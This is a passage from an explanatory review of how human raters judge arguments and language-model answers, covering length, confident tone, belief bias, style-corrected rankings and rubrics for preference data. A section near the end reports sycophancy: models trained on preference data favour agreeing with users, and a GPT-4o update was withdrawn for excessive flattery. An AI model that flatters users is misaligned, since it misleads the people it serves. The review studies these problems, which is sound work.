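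Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones by calculating the chance that a person rated a random right answer as more likely to be correct than a random wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about reliability that was missing from the explanations. People's scores improved when the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Confident wording can thus help readers considerably if it reflects what the writer knows.

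### Length

A longer argument has more room for evidence, so people may learn to treat length as a sign of strength. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler tested this with 120 psychology students in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (1985). Each student read an interview with someone who opposed preserving the environment and gave three arguments. The arguments were either strong or weak, and either long (about 160 words) or short (71 to 83 words). The long and short versions contained essentially the same information. One weak argument was that future generations won't be around to enjoy the environment because a third world war will destroy most life.

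Wood and colleagues had earlier asked the students to list what they knew about preservation and what they had done for it. The table gives the students' opinions after reading, on a scale from 1 to 15 where higher numbers mean less support for preservation. Their average before reading was 2.18.

| | Strong, long | Strong, short | Weak, long | Weak, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who listed least | 4.92 | 3.59 | 5.86 | 4.21 |
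| Students who listed most | 4.01 | 3.95 | 2.93 | 2.76 |

Students who listed little knowledge were more persuaded by the long versions, while those who listed a lot were more persuaded by the strong arguments. The evidence is modest because each figure comes from only 8 to 14 students, and the overall test of whether the effect of length depended on knowledge was not significant.

Students also rated how strong, convincing, careful and fair the arguments were. Even those who knew little gave the strong arguments about 10.5 out of 15 and the weak ones about 6.4, and length made no reliable difference to these ratings. They could apparently recognize the better arguments when asked, even though this recognition didn't determine how far they changed their minds. This is a reason to ask raters how good the reasoning is instead of which argument persuaded them, although few real arguments are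 as easy to dismiss as the one about a world war.

Explanations from language models have a similar effect. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. But longer explanations didn't make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong. When the model gave a wrong answer with an explanation, participants answered correctly 17.2% of the time.

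Raters may do somewhat better when they can compare answers. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) reports that people who ranked several responses trusted those with explanations more, but trusted them less if the explanation was false. The benefit depends on raters noticing the falsehood, which Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers rarely did.

### What raters miss in assertive answers

Hosking and colleagues had language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They defined ten types of error: harmful content, poor grammar or spelling, acting beyond a chatbot's role, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresenting the request, and self-contradiction. One group of crowd workers marked which errors each answer contained. A separate group, who hadn't seen the list, gave each answer an overall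 score from 1 to 5 using whatever criteria they thought important. Each answer got four ratings from each group.

The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. Hosking and colleagues conclude that overall scores give too little weight to accuracy. The small effect of factual errors may also be due to the first group labelling them inaccurately, which would make even an important error look unimportant.

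Raters' agreement on factual errors was 0.64 by Gwet's AC1, which Hosking and colleagues call good. But errors were rare, and AC1 would also have been 0.64 if every rater had marked about 16% of answers as containing errors at random. Combining four such raters by the study's rule, which counts a tie as half an error, would have given an error rate of about 7%, close to the actual 6%. The raters probably didn't mark at random, but the agreement figure can't rule it out.

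To check whether raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues placed some answers under the wrong request. For example, correct instructions for making sloe gin might appear under a question about cleaning an oven. The swap makes the answer irrelevant but doesn't introduce factual errors or self-contradictions. Raters scored the mismatched answer lower than the other answer in over 97% of cases, so nearly all were paying attention. But they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in mismatched answers, although they had been told to judge each criterion separately and to judge facts regardless of the request.

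This is a halo effect, in which an overall impression affects the scores on separate criteria. Some raters may instead have taken "factually incorrect" to mean "the wrong answer to this question", but that explains the extra self-contradictions less well. Rates of repetition, refusal and wrong formatting, which readers can usually see at a glance, didn't rise. Raters may therefore rely on their overall impression mainly when an error takes effort to check.

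For a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues had models write 1,500 new answers. The models received either no style instruction or one of four: to sound cautious and uncertain, to sound authoritative and persuasive, to use simple words as if to a child, or to use complex language like an expert. Raters didn't see these instructions. As before, one group marked errors and another gave overall scores, while a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. Because the instructions might change how many errors the models actually made, the researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

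| Instruction to the model | Factual errors marked by the crowd | Factual errors found by the authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The figures are shares of answers, excluding refusals. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. If the authors' sample was typical, the crowd caught at most 9% of the assertive answers that contained factual errors and at most 57% of the cautious ones, even if every mark was correct. The pattern was similar for misrepresentations of the request.

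The authors' percentages are less precise than they look because they seem to come from only 14 errors in 57 assertive answers and 6 in 48 cautious ones. The assertive answers may not have been less accurate. It is clearer that the crowd marked less than a third as many errors in assertive answers as in cautious ones, while the authors found no such drop. Complex language had little effect on how many factual errors the crowd marked.

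Haste probably contributed. Raters earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time, they had to read the request and two answers, check for several types of error and look up facts on Google or Wikipedia.

Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, and complexity at 0.53. The first figure is hard to interpret because raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, under the heading "Persuasiveness", and good answers may simply be more persuasive. The tone instructions provide better evidence because the researchers chose the tone. Cautious answers got the lowest overall scores, and assertive answers scored slightly higher than those written without special instructions. Raters also preferred longer answers, up to the point where they became repetitive.

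The study's "expert" labels came from the researchers themselves, who acknowledge that they weren't strictly unbiased. The study also covered summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, not arguments. Readers usually have to look something up to find a false claim in a product description, but they can find a gap in an argument by thinking it through. Tone might therefore matter less for arguments, though raters in a hurry may skip the thinking just as they skip looking things up.

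### Arguments for wrong answers

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing how people judge arguments. They took 100 commonsense questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge, and chose the right answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer, each at most two sentences long. Crowd workers with at least an undergraduate degree then rated how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table averages the results for the two kinds of question.

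| What raters saw with the answer | Right answers | Wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| Argument for it | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Argument against it | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both arguments | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Raters distinguished right from wrong answers best when they saw no argument. Supporting arguments made wrong answers look more plausible but also made right answers look less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that people grow suspicious when someone argues that an obvious answer is merely plausible.

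In one question, Riley uses a blanket to keep warm, and raters judge whether Riley first needed to get it from the closet. The opposing argument is that Riley already has the blanket, so any fetching "must have already occurred". This argument fails because the question is about what happened before Riley used the blanket. Yet the average rating was 3.2 points lower with the argument than without it, on a scale whose ends are four points apart. The example is extreme and rests on few raters, but it shows that a short, confident fallacy can override raters' common sense.

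The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of raters may explain part of the change. For example, less attentive raters would also have rated right and wrong answers more alike. But those differences can't explain why wrong answers scored nearly a full point higher with a supporting argument than with an opposing one, because both sets of ratings came from the new study.

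Seeing both arguments helped raters only a little. This weakens the case for showing them an objection alongside each argument, at least if a model writes the objection whether or not there is a good one. A correct objection, like the explanation of the marriage puzzle in Trouche and colleagues' experiments, may well work better.

Longer arguments weren't more effective. With each extra word, the rating change was 0.002 to 0.004 points lower, or at most about 0.08 points lower for 20 extra words. But the arguments were limited to two sentences, so their length varied too little to show how raters would respond to a page of text.

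### Correcting rankings for style

Public rankings of language models provide much more data on length. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) analyses comparisons that users made during ordinary chats. An answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. Nearly nine in ten of these users had a college degree. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they assumed the model was thinking harder.

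The preference for length can be even stronger when raters judge a specific criterion. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, raters judging the relevance of Hindi answers preferred the longer one 85.6% of the time. This figure isn't typical, since raters chose longer answers more often in Hindi than in any other language in the benchmark.

Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models, introduced a correction for style in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, which LMSYS (2024) published, describe how it works. They add a term for style to the Bradley-Terry formula. With length as the only style feature, it becomes

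P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + γz)))

Here r_A and r_B are the models' scores, z is the length of A's answer minus the length of B's, divided by their total length, and γ is the strength of users' preference for length. Because of this division, a 20-token difference matters much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (z = 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (z = 0.02). If two models have equal scores, γ is 1 and A's answer is three times as long as B's, then z is 0.5 and A wins about 62% of the time. The method estimates γ and the models' scores together from users' choices.

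The correction covers headers, bold text and lists as well as length, which had the largest effect. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Scale AI found similar shifts a year later. In its analysis, controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth place. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the method to emojis and emotional tone.

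This kind of correction can remove too much. The formula already accounts for how good each model usually is, so γ mainly reflects whether a model wins more often when its answer is longer than usual. Some of those longer answers win because they contain more reasoning, but the correction treats that advantage as style. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose randomized trials to address it. The problem could be serious for contested arguments, because answering a counterargument takes extra words. A corrected ranking shows which models users would prefer if all answers were equally long, but it doesn't show which models reason better.

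### Is good style part of a good argument?

Raters may be right to reward clear and confident writing. Clarity, arrangement and credibility are all criteria of effectiveness in Wachsmuth and colleagues' taxonomy, so a clear argument is better in one respect than a muddled version of it. A preference for this style isn't a bias if developers want a model that writes persuasively.

Fluency's influence on ratings can be a problem for developers who want a model that reasons well. Rearranging an argument or simplifying its words doesn't change whether the premises support the conclusion, so a rater who judges only cogency should give the original and the reworded version the same score.

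Persuasion research seems to show that people respond to strong arguments when they think carefully, but "strong" in this research needn't mean sound. As *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) explains, the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo classed a message as strong if readers had mostly favourable thoughts about it, so a message containing a fallacy that nobody noticed could count as strong. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* adds that such studies mixed up how well an argument supports its claim with how desirable the claimed consequences are. For example, someone who promises that a tax cut will make everybody rich describes a very attractive outcome but may give no reason to expect it.

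Raters have better reason to reward clarity than confidence. Clear writing helps readers follow each step, which should make both mistakes and good points easier to find. Confidence, however, can change what an argument claims. For example, "this policy will reduce crime" needs more support than "this policy may reduce crime". If the only evidence is one small study, the cautious version is better reasoned, and a rater who prefers the confident one is misjudging cogency. But if twenty large studies agree, the confident version is justified and the caution is misleading. A rater has to look at the evidence, not the tone, to tell whether the confidence is justified.

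## How do raters' own opinions sway them?

People rate an argument higher when they already agree with its conclusion, and telling them to ignore their opinions doesn't prevent this. Belief bias is accepting an argument because its conclusion seems true. Myside bias is judging arguments for one's own side more leniently than arguments for the other side. Ditto (2018) observes in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* that people are generally unaware of their own political bias, so a rater can be biased while trying to be fair.

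### Logic against belief

Belief bias is easiest to measure with syllogisms, because logic alone settles whether the conclusion follows. Suppose that nothing addictive is cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. These premises imply that some cigarettes aren't addictive, which is hard to believe. The conclusion that some addictive things aren't cigarettes is true in real life, but it doesn't follow, because the premises leave open that every addictive thing is a cigarette.

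In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave students problems of this kind, most of them embedded in short news-style passages. The table shows how often the students accepted the conclusion.

| Conclusion | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
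| Valid but unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid but believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid and unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

The students took some account of logic, since they accepted unbelievable conclusions far more often when these followed from the premises. But in every experiment they accepted more invalid arguments for believable conclusions than valid arguments for unbelievable ones. In *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, Robison and Unsworth (2016) also found that the 157 people they tested were slower and less accurate when logic and belief conflicted.

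In the second experiment, most students explained their answers aloud. Of the 25 who mentioned both premises when discussing a valid but unbelievable conclusion, 24 accepted it, compared with 5 of the other 23. Attention to the premises may have protected students from the bias, or students who had already accepted the conclusion may have cited the premises to justify their answer.

### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

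The best-known study of myside bias is a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. They chose 48 Stanford students with firm views on the death penalty, half for and half against, and showed each student two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online with 118 people. The table gives the average ratings of how convincing each invented study was, on a scale from −8 to 8.

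| | Study finding deterrence | Study finding none |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the death penalty, 1979 | 1.4 | −1.8 |
| Opponents, 1979 | −2.1 | 0.1 |
| Supporters, replication | 4.0 | −0.1 |
| Opponents, replication | −1.5 | 0.7 |

Lord and colleagues also reported a more famous result, that both sides became more extreme after reading the same mixed evidence. This result has replicated poorly. The original study asked students to estimate how far their own views had moved. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that instead compared attitudes before and after has found the two sides moving apart. The original experiment also had no control group. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied which studies people read, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence.

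Other designs have produced some polarization. Taber and Lodge, in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found it on affirmative action and gun control, especially among people with the strongest views. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* concludes that it does occur, but infrequently. The dispute matters less for preference data, because developers record only people's ratings of a study, not whether it moved them, and the bias in ratings replicates well. A person can rate a study as unconvincing and still be moved by it.

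### Scrutiny of unwelcome arguments

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, studied how this bias comes about. They had 54 undergraduates rate 14 short arguments, one for each side of seven issues, from 1 (very weak) to 7 (very strong). Each argument had one premise and one conclusion. For example, one argument was that the death penalty should be abolished because innocent people may be sentenced to death, and the opposing argument was that it should be kept because an executed person can't commit another crime. They had recorded the students' opinions four to six weeks earlier.

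On five of the seven issues, students with firm views rated the opposing argument only about half as strong as the one for their own side. The exceptions were executing murderers under 16 and random alcohol checks on drivers, which were probably less familiar topics. The bias extended beyond students with extreme views. Across all students, support for abolishing the death penalty correlated at 0.73 with the rated strength of the argument for abolition and at −0.71 with that of the argument against it.

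Students also spent longer reading unwelcome arguments. When they later listed their thoughts on the conclusions, they mostly listed objections to those they disagreed with. Edwards and Smith infer that people take a welcome argument more or less at face value but search their memory for reasons to reject an unwelcome one. If so, even careful raters may be unfair, because they may scrutinize only the arguments they disagree with.

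Part of the disagreement may have been legitimate. Neither death-penalty argument includes a premise about how much weight to give an innocent person's death against a future crime, so readers must supply their own, which will differ with their values. Readers have less to fill in when arguments are longer, but their opinions still sway their ratings. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024), 152 Americans rated 75-word arguments on topics such as abortion and gun control, and again preferred those that matched their beliefs.

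Deans-Browne and Singmann report three experiments on this question in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*. People rated good arguments above bad ones, but their prior beliefs affected the ratings more. In the first experiment, the effect of belief was about three times as large as the effect of argument quality, as Hedrih (2025) reports in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*. That ratio depends on the materials, since quality would have had a larger effect if the bad arguments had been worse.

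A more telling check in the third experiment used arguments written to be self-contradictory. One was that abortion protects women's health, that it treats human lives as disposable, and that it should therefore be legal. The left-leaning and right-leaning versions of these arguments used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Participants on both sides still gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own politics.

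The speaker's apparent side can sway raters in the same way as the argument's conclusion. *The partisan penalty*, which covers four studies with 4,406 participants, reports that people's ratings of a political reason followed the party label attached to it, and reversed when the researchers swapped the labels. Bias also appears outside the United States. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) found that 840 British adults rated identical arguments about immigration differently depending on their attitude to immigrants.

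### When doubt is reasonable

It can be rational to distrust an argument because of its conclusion. Anyone shown a neat proof that 1 equals 2 should assume that it contains a mistake, even before finding one. Less certain cases work the same way. Suppose a reader is 95% sure that a claim is false, and that a search for arguments would turn up a sound-looking one for 60% of true claims but only 20% of false ones. After reading such an argument, the reader should think the claim true with probability

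(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.03 / 0.22 ≈ 0.14

The argument has nearly tripled the claim's probability for this reader, who should still think the argument probably has a hidden flaw. Someone who started out 95% sure of the claim would be equally right to end up about 98% sure after reading the same argument.

Edwards and Smith also defend the uneven scrutiny. They argue that looking for a fallacy takes effort, so it makes sense to look where one is likely to be. Similarly, when an experiment contradicts a well-established result, scientists check the equipment first.

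The strength of this defence depends partly on whether people had good grounds for their prior opinion. Edwards and Smith doubt that most people did when they formed their views on abortion or gay rights. Their participants also tended to repeat one objection in different words, especially when they felt strongly about the issue, and repeating an objection doesn't strengthen the case against an argument.

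The defence also concerns whether to believe the conclusion, which isn't what a rater of reasoning has to decide. A reader who searches the proof that 1 equals 2 thoroughly and finds no flaw can still doubt the conclusion, but they have no specific reason to mark a step as weak. Saving effort is also a poor reason for a paid rater to skip checking a welcome argument, because checking it is part of the job. And a prior opinion can't justify rating the same contradictory sentences as better reasoning when they end in a conclusion the rater agrees with.

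### Telling raters to set their opinions aside

Builders of argument corpora often rely on telling raters to ignore their own views. The IBM team, for example, asked workers whether they would recommend an argument regardless of their opinion on the topic. Edwards and Smith more explicitly told students to judge how far the conclusion followed from the premise, not whether it was true, and reminded them that agreeing with a conclusion differs from finding the argument strong. The large differences in the students' ratings arose despite these instructions.

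In their third experiment, Evans and colleagues told students to say "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed from the passage, and repeated this at the end of the instructions. Students still accepted 67% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 6% of those with unbelievable ones. This 61-point gap was no smaller than the 53-point gap in the second experiment.

Neither study randomly assigned who received the instruction, so it may have helped a little. A more pointed warning might help more. *Simple Logic Warnings Improve Climate Argumentation Across Prior Beliefs and Political Identities* reports three studies with 3,000 participants, in which prior beliefs dominated people's judgments in neutral contexts. As the title says, warnings about logic improved climate argumentation among people with different beliefs and political identities.

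Some people can judge an argument's strength separately from whether they agree with it. Cooper and colleagues' experts agreed on a critique's strength while disagreeing about its conclusion, but they had far more time than a crowd worker. A simpler precaution is to pair only arguments for the same side, as Habernal and Gurevych did. A rater who supports compulsory physical education then has no side to favour, although they may still prefer whichever argument matches their own reasons. Developers who want a model to argue well for both sides could collect many of their comparisons this way.

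### The case for keeping every rating

If opinions affect ratings this much, one response is to stop treating differences between raters as errors. This perspectivist position is why Romberg and colleagues want datasets to keep every rater's label. They also want researchers to publish information about each rater. A single averaged score can completely hide a minority view, which may later become the majority view. The average is also a poor guide for anyone writing for a particular audience.

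When a majority vote decides the label, the mix of opinions in the rater pool matters a great deal. Suppose two equally good arguments support opposite sides, raters prefer the argument for their own side 80% of the time, and 70% of raters favour side A. The argument for A then wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of single votes. With 25 votes per pair, it wins the majority about nine times in ten. Collecting more votes makes A's win almost certain, and nobody could tell from the majority label that the arguments were equally good.

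Few existing datasets would let anyone detect whether raters' opinions sway their judgments. Of the 103 datasets in Romberg and colleagues' survey, 45 include no information about the annotators. Five record the annotators' stance on the topic, and three record their political views. Only 24 include individual ratings, and Romberg and colleagues consider 14 of those relevant to perspectivist work. For one of these, equal numbers of liberals and conservatives rated newspaper editorials. But more than half of the manually annotated datasets used students and researchers with a background in computational linguistics or computer science as annotators.

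Romberg and colleagues also ran a pilot to show that the choice of annotators matters. They imagined a model that had perfectly learned one group's average ratings and measured how far it would be from another group's. On the 304 debate-portal arguments, a model that perfectly predicted the students' average ratings would miss the experts' average for overall quality by 0.69 points, on a scale whose ends are two points apart. Further training on the students' ratings could not reduce that error.

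The pilot is weaker evidence for different perspectives than it looks. The students read reworded criteria, so they may have been answering different questions. The crowd workers don't seem to share a distinct point of view either. When Romberg and colleagues pooled their ratings with the experts', alpha for overall quality was 0.18. Ten workers and three experts rated each argument, which makes 45 pairs of workers, 3 pairs of experts and 30 mixed pairs. Alpha was 0.14 among workers and 0.44 among experts, so the mixed pairs must have averaged about 0.21. Crowd workers therefore agreed slightly more with experts than with one another. This is roughly what we would expect if the workers were making much the same judgment as the experts but with a lot more random error, although the gap between the two groups' averages suggests that their standards also differed somewhat.

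Romberg and colleagues also compared the groups' distributions of ratings using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far ratings would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. This distance can't be smaller than the gap between the two averages. But the reported distance between students and experts is 0.158, while their averages differ by 0.69, or 0.34 if the scale is shrunk to run from 0 to 1. The reported figure must therefore measure something else, so it remains unclear whether models that learn the whole distribution would transfer better between groups.

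Nor did the pilot sort raters by opinion, so it can't show how much of the disagreement came from their views on the topics.

### Telling mistakes from points of view

Some disagreement is simply error. A student who accepts an invalid syllogism because its conclusion is true has made a mistake, and a dataset need not preserve it as an alternative perspective. Romberg and colleagues accept that individual ratings mix errors with legitimate differences, and that researchers are only beginning to develop ways to separate them.

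One way to separate raters' lasting differences from random error is to have the same person rate the same argument twice, far enough apart (some weeks) that they don't simply remember their first answer. Suppose different raters' scores correlate at 0.12, while one rater's first and second scores correlate at 0.50. Then about 12% of the variation reflects a standard that raters share, 38% reflects lasting differences between raters, and 50% is random error. If the second correlation were only 0.15, nearly all the disagreement would be random error, and there would be few individual perspectives to preserve. Toledo and colleagues collected repeat ratings, but they compared the crowd's vote shares and not each worker's answers, so their results can't separate the two.

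A lasting difference between raters can still come from bias, since a rater with a strong myside bias will repeat it. Asking raters for their reasons can help separate bias from legitimate disagreement. Suppose two people reject the argument that the death penalty may kill the innocent. One writes that saving future victims matters more, which is a value judgment. The other writes that no court has ever sentenced an innocent person to death, which is demonstrably false. Researchers could reasonably keep the first rating and discard the second. But people can invent a respectable reason after the fact, so researchers could also reverse the argument's conclusion or party label and see whether the rating reverses too.

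### Preference for agreeable answers

In chatbot data, the relevant opinion is often one the user has just expressed. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) examined about 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset Anthropic collected to train helpful models. They had a language model label how the two answers differed on features such as truthfulness, tone and agreement with the user, then estimated which features predicted the rater's choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors. In a separate test, people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a misconception to a correct one.

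The crowd workers in Anthropic's dataset both wrote the users' messages and chose between the answers, so an answer that agreed with the user usually agreed with the rater. A rater who reads someone else's conversation may not care whether the model agrees with that person, but still has their own opinions. Having different people write the messages and rate the answers would remove flattery of the rater, but not myside bias.

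In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025), participants talked to a chatbot about personal conflicts and rated its answers as higher in quality when it took their side.

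## Do rubrics with several criteria help?

A rubric can show why raters disagree, but there is little evidence that it makes lay raters better judges of arguments. When student markers received a rubric in an essay experiment, their marks shifted in favour of the essay that failed to answer the question. A simplified rubric brought crowd workers' average ratings fairly close to experts' on some texts but not on others. In a 2026 experiment, lawyers came closer to the intended quality ranking when they chose between two documents than when they scored each one with an expert-written rubric. However, they may partly have been choosing the longer document.

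### What a rubric is supposed to do

A rubric is a written list of defined criteria that raters use to score an answer. It should give raters a shared definition of "good", so that one doesn't judge the evidence while another judges the tone. It should also draw their attention to things they neglect, such as whether an argument answers objections. And because raters score each criterion separately, researchers can see which criteria they disagree on.

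*Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (Ng, Lauscher and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a forum post defending a government's right to censor speech. Its writer argues that free speech is bad because people could then challenge "Our Leader's" beliefs, and that if everyone just agreed with him, nobody would need the firing squads. Three trained linguists scored the post from 1 to 5.

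| | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reasonableness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguist 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Linguist 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Linguist 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Linguists 1 and 2 agreed on cogency but were four points apart on effectiveness, because linguist 2 read the post as irony and linguist 1 didn't. The overall scores in the last column don't show this, and on those scores alone, linguists 1 and 3 seem to agree and linguist 2 looks like the outlier.

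### How it can fail

Because of the halo effect, a rater's scores on five criteria may all reflect one overall impression, in which case they contain no more information than a single score. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowd workers marked extra factual errors in answers whose only fault was being off topic.

It is hard to tell from the scores alone whether there is a halo effect, in which raters' overall impression shapes their judgment on each criterion. In *SpeechCritic* (2026), raters compared pairs of speech recordings on five criteria and also chose the better one overall. An equally weighted sum of their votes on the five criteria predicted the majority's overall choice 93.0% of the time. The paper treats this as evidence that the criteria form a coherent rubric, but a strong halo effect would produce the same figure.

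Criteria can also overlap, so one virtue counts several times. A developer who averaged the eleven narrow criteria in Wachsmuth and colleagues' taxonomy would give effectiveness 45% of the weight and cogency 27%, because effectiveness has five criteria and cogency has three. Even Cooper and colleagues' expert raters could be unsure whether a flaw should count against a critique's centrality or its strength.

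Long rubrics are also tiring. Raters in the 2017 crowd study gave each argument fifteen scores. At the US minimum wage, their pay covered only about three seconds per score, even if reading the argument took no time.

### How weights reverse a ranking

Even with accurate scores, someone has to decide how much each criterion counts. Here are two invented arguments for charging drivers to enter a city centre. Argument A draws on studies from several cities and explains why they apply here, but it is clumsily written and barely mentions the objection that some drivers can't afford the charge. Argument B is clearer and answers that objection at length, but its evidence comes from one city. A rater scores both from 1 to 5 on each criterion.

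| | Argument A | Argument B |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the conclusion | 5 | 3 |
| Clarity | 3 | 4 |
| Answers to objections | 2 | 4 |
| Average with equal weights | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| Average with weights of 60%, 20% and 20% | 4.00 | 3.40 |

B wins with equal weights, and A wins if support counts for 60%. A leads by two points on support and trails by an average of 1.5 on the other two criteria. If those two share the remaining weight equally, A wins whenever the weight w on support satisfies

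2w > 1.5(1 − w), or w > 0.43

A developer who turned these scores into preference data would therefore record opposite winners from the same ratings, depending on how the criteria were weighted, and no theory of argument specifies the weights. Holistic judgments have the same problem, but it is harder to see because each rater weighs the criteria privately and perhaps differently each time. With a rubric, developers can at least store the separate scores and change the weights later.

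Weights matter less when scores on the criteria are correlated. In *SpeechCritic*, a model that could weight each criterion differently predicted the overall choice no better than equal weights did (92.1%). But a rubric is most useful when an argument is strong on one criterion and weak on another, and the result then depends on the weights.

### The reasons lay raters already give

Lay raters have their own criteria even when nobody gives them any. Without giving guidelines, Habernal and Gurevych asked crowd workers to explain their choices between arguments. In a follow-up study, they sorted these explanations into 17 types of reason and had crowd workers apply the types to 9,111 pairs of arguments. Wachsmuth and colleagues had expert scores for 736 of these pairs, and checked whether the experts had scored the two arguments differently on the criterion that matched the crowd workers' reason.

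| Reason for the choice | Pairs | Similar expert criterion | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner has more detail, facts or examples, or better reasoning | 536 | Local sufficiency | 0.63 |
| Loser has no credible evidence | 115 | Local acceptability | 0.49 |
| Winner is clear and well written | 86 | Clarity | 0.68 |
| Winner is objective or discusses other views | 79 | Global sufficiency | 0.69 |
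| Loser is abusive | 34 | Global acceptability | 1.00 |
| Loser is unclear | 18 | Clarity | 0.91 |
| Loser gives irrelevant reasons | 16 | Local relevance | 0.45 |
| Loser is off topic | 10 | Local relevance | 0.95 |

The correlations are Kendall's tau. Most are fairly high because each covers only the pairs where someone gave that reason, and those pairs tend to differ clearly. For comparison, the choice of the more convincing argument correlated at 0.64 with overall quality across all 736 pairs.

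Lay raters clearly notice abuse, confusion and missing evidence without a rubric. Wachsmuth and colleagues conclude that theory adequately covers nearly all the reasons raters gave. However, raters mentioned objectivity or other views, which the theory also includes, in only 11% of pairs. Few of these debate-portal texts answer counterarguments well, so there was often little to praise. Raters could still have complained about the omission, but the list of reasons they gave has no entry for that complaint. A rubric could bring this kind of neglected criterion to their attention.

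The most common reason, given for 73% of the pairs, is too broad to be much use. It covers both "more details" and "better reasoning", so the reasons of a rater impressed by length and one who had checked the logic could get the same label. It correlated with the experts' overall scores at 0.65, almost the same as the choice of winner alone. A rubric for lay raters should ask separately how much evidence the argument offers and whether that evidence supports the conclusion.

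Other distinctions in the theory seem too fine for a lay rubric. Raters' complaints that an argument was off topic correlated at 0.95 with the experts' scores for both local and global relevance, so having two relevance criteria added nothing. Their complaints about irrelevant reasons correlated less with local relevance (0.45) than with credibility (0.80). They may have called a reason irrelevant when they didn't believe it. But these figures come from 10 and 16 pairs, and they can't show whether the lay raters or the experts failed to distinguish the criteria.

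The reasons raters give for a choice are also of little use for judging an argument's absolute quality. Losing arguments that raters criticized for giving irrelevant reasons had an average expert score of 1.60 for overall quality, on the scale from 1 to 3. Winning arguments that raters praised as thought-provoking averaged 1.50.

### A simpler rubric for crowd workers

In the 2017 crowd study, workers chose "cannot judge" for about 4% of ratings, most often when rating whether an argument rebuts counterarguments. The experts hardly ever chose it. Wachsmuth and colleagues concluded that the task needed simpler or stricter guidelines. Ng and colleagues followed this suggestion when they built GAQCorpus, which contains 5,295 texts from debate forums, a question-and-answer site and restaurant reviews. For the reviews, they treated the star rating as the claim and the text as the argument for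 it.

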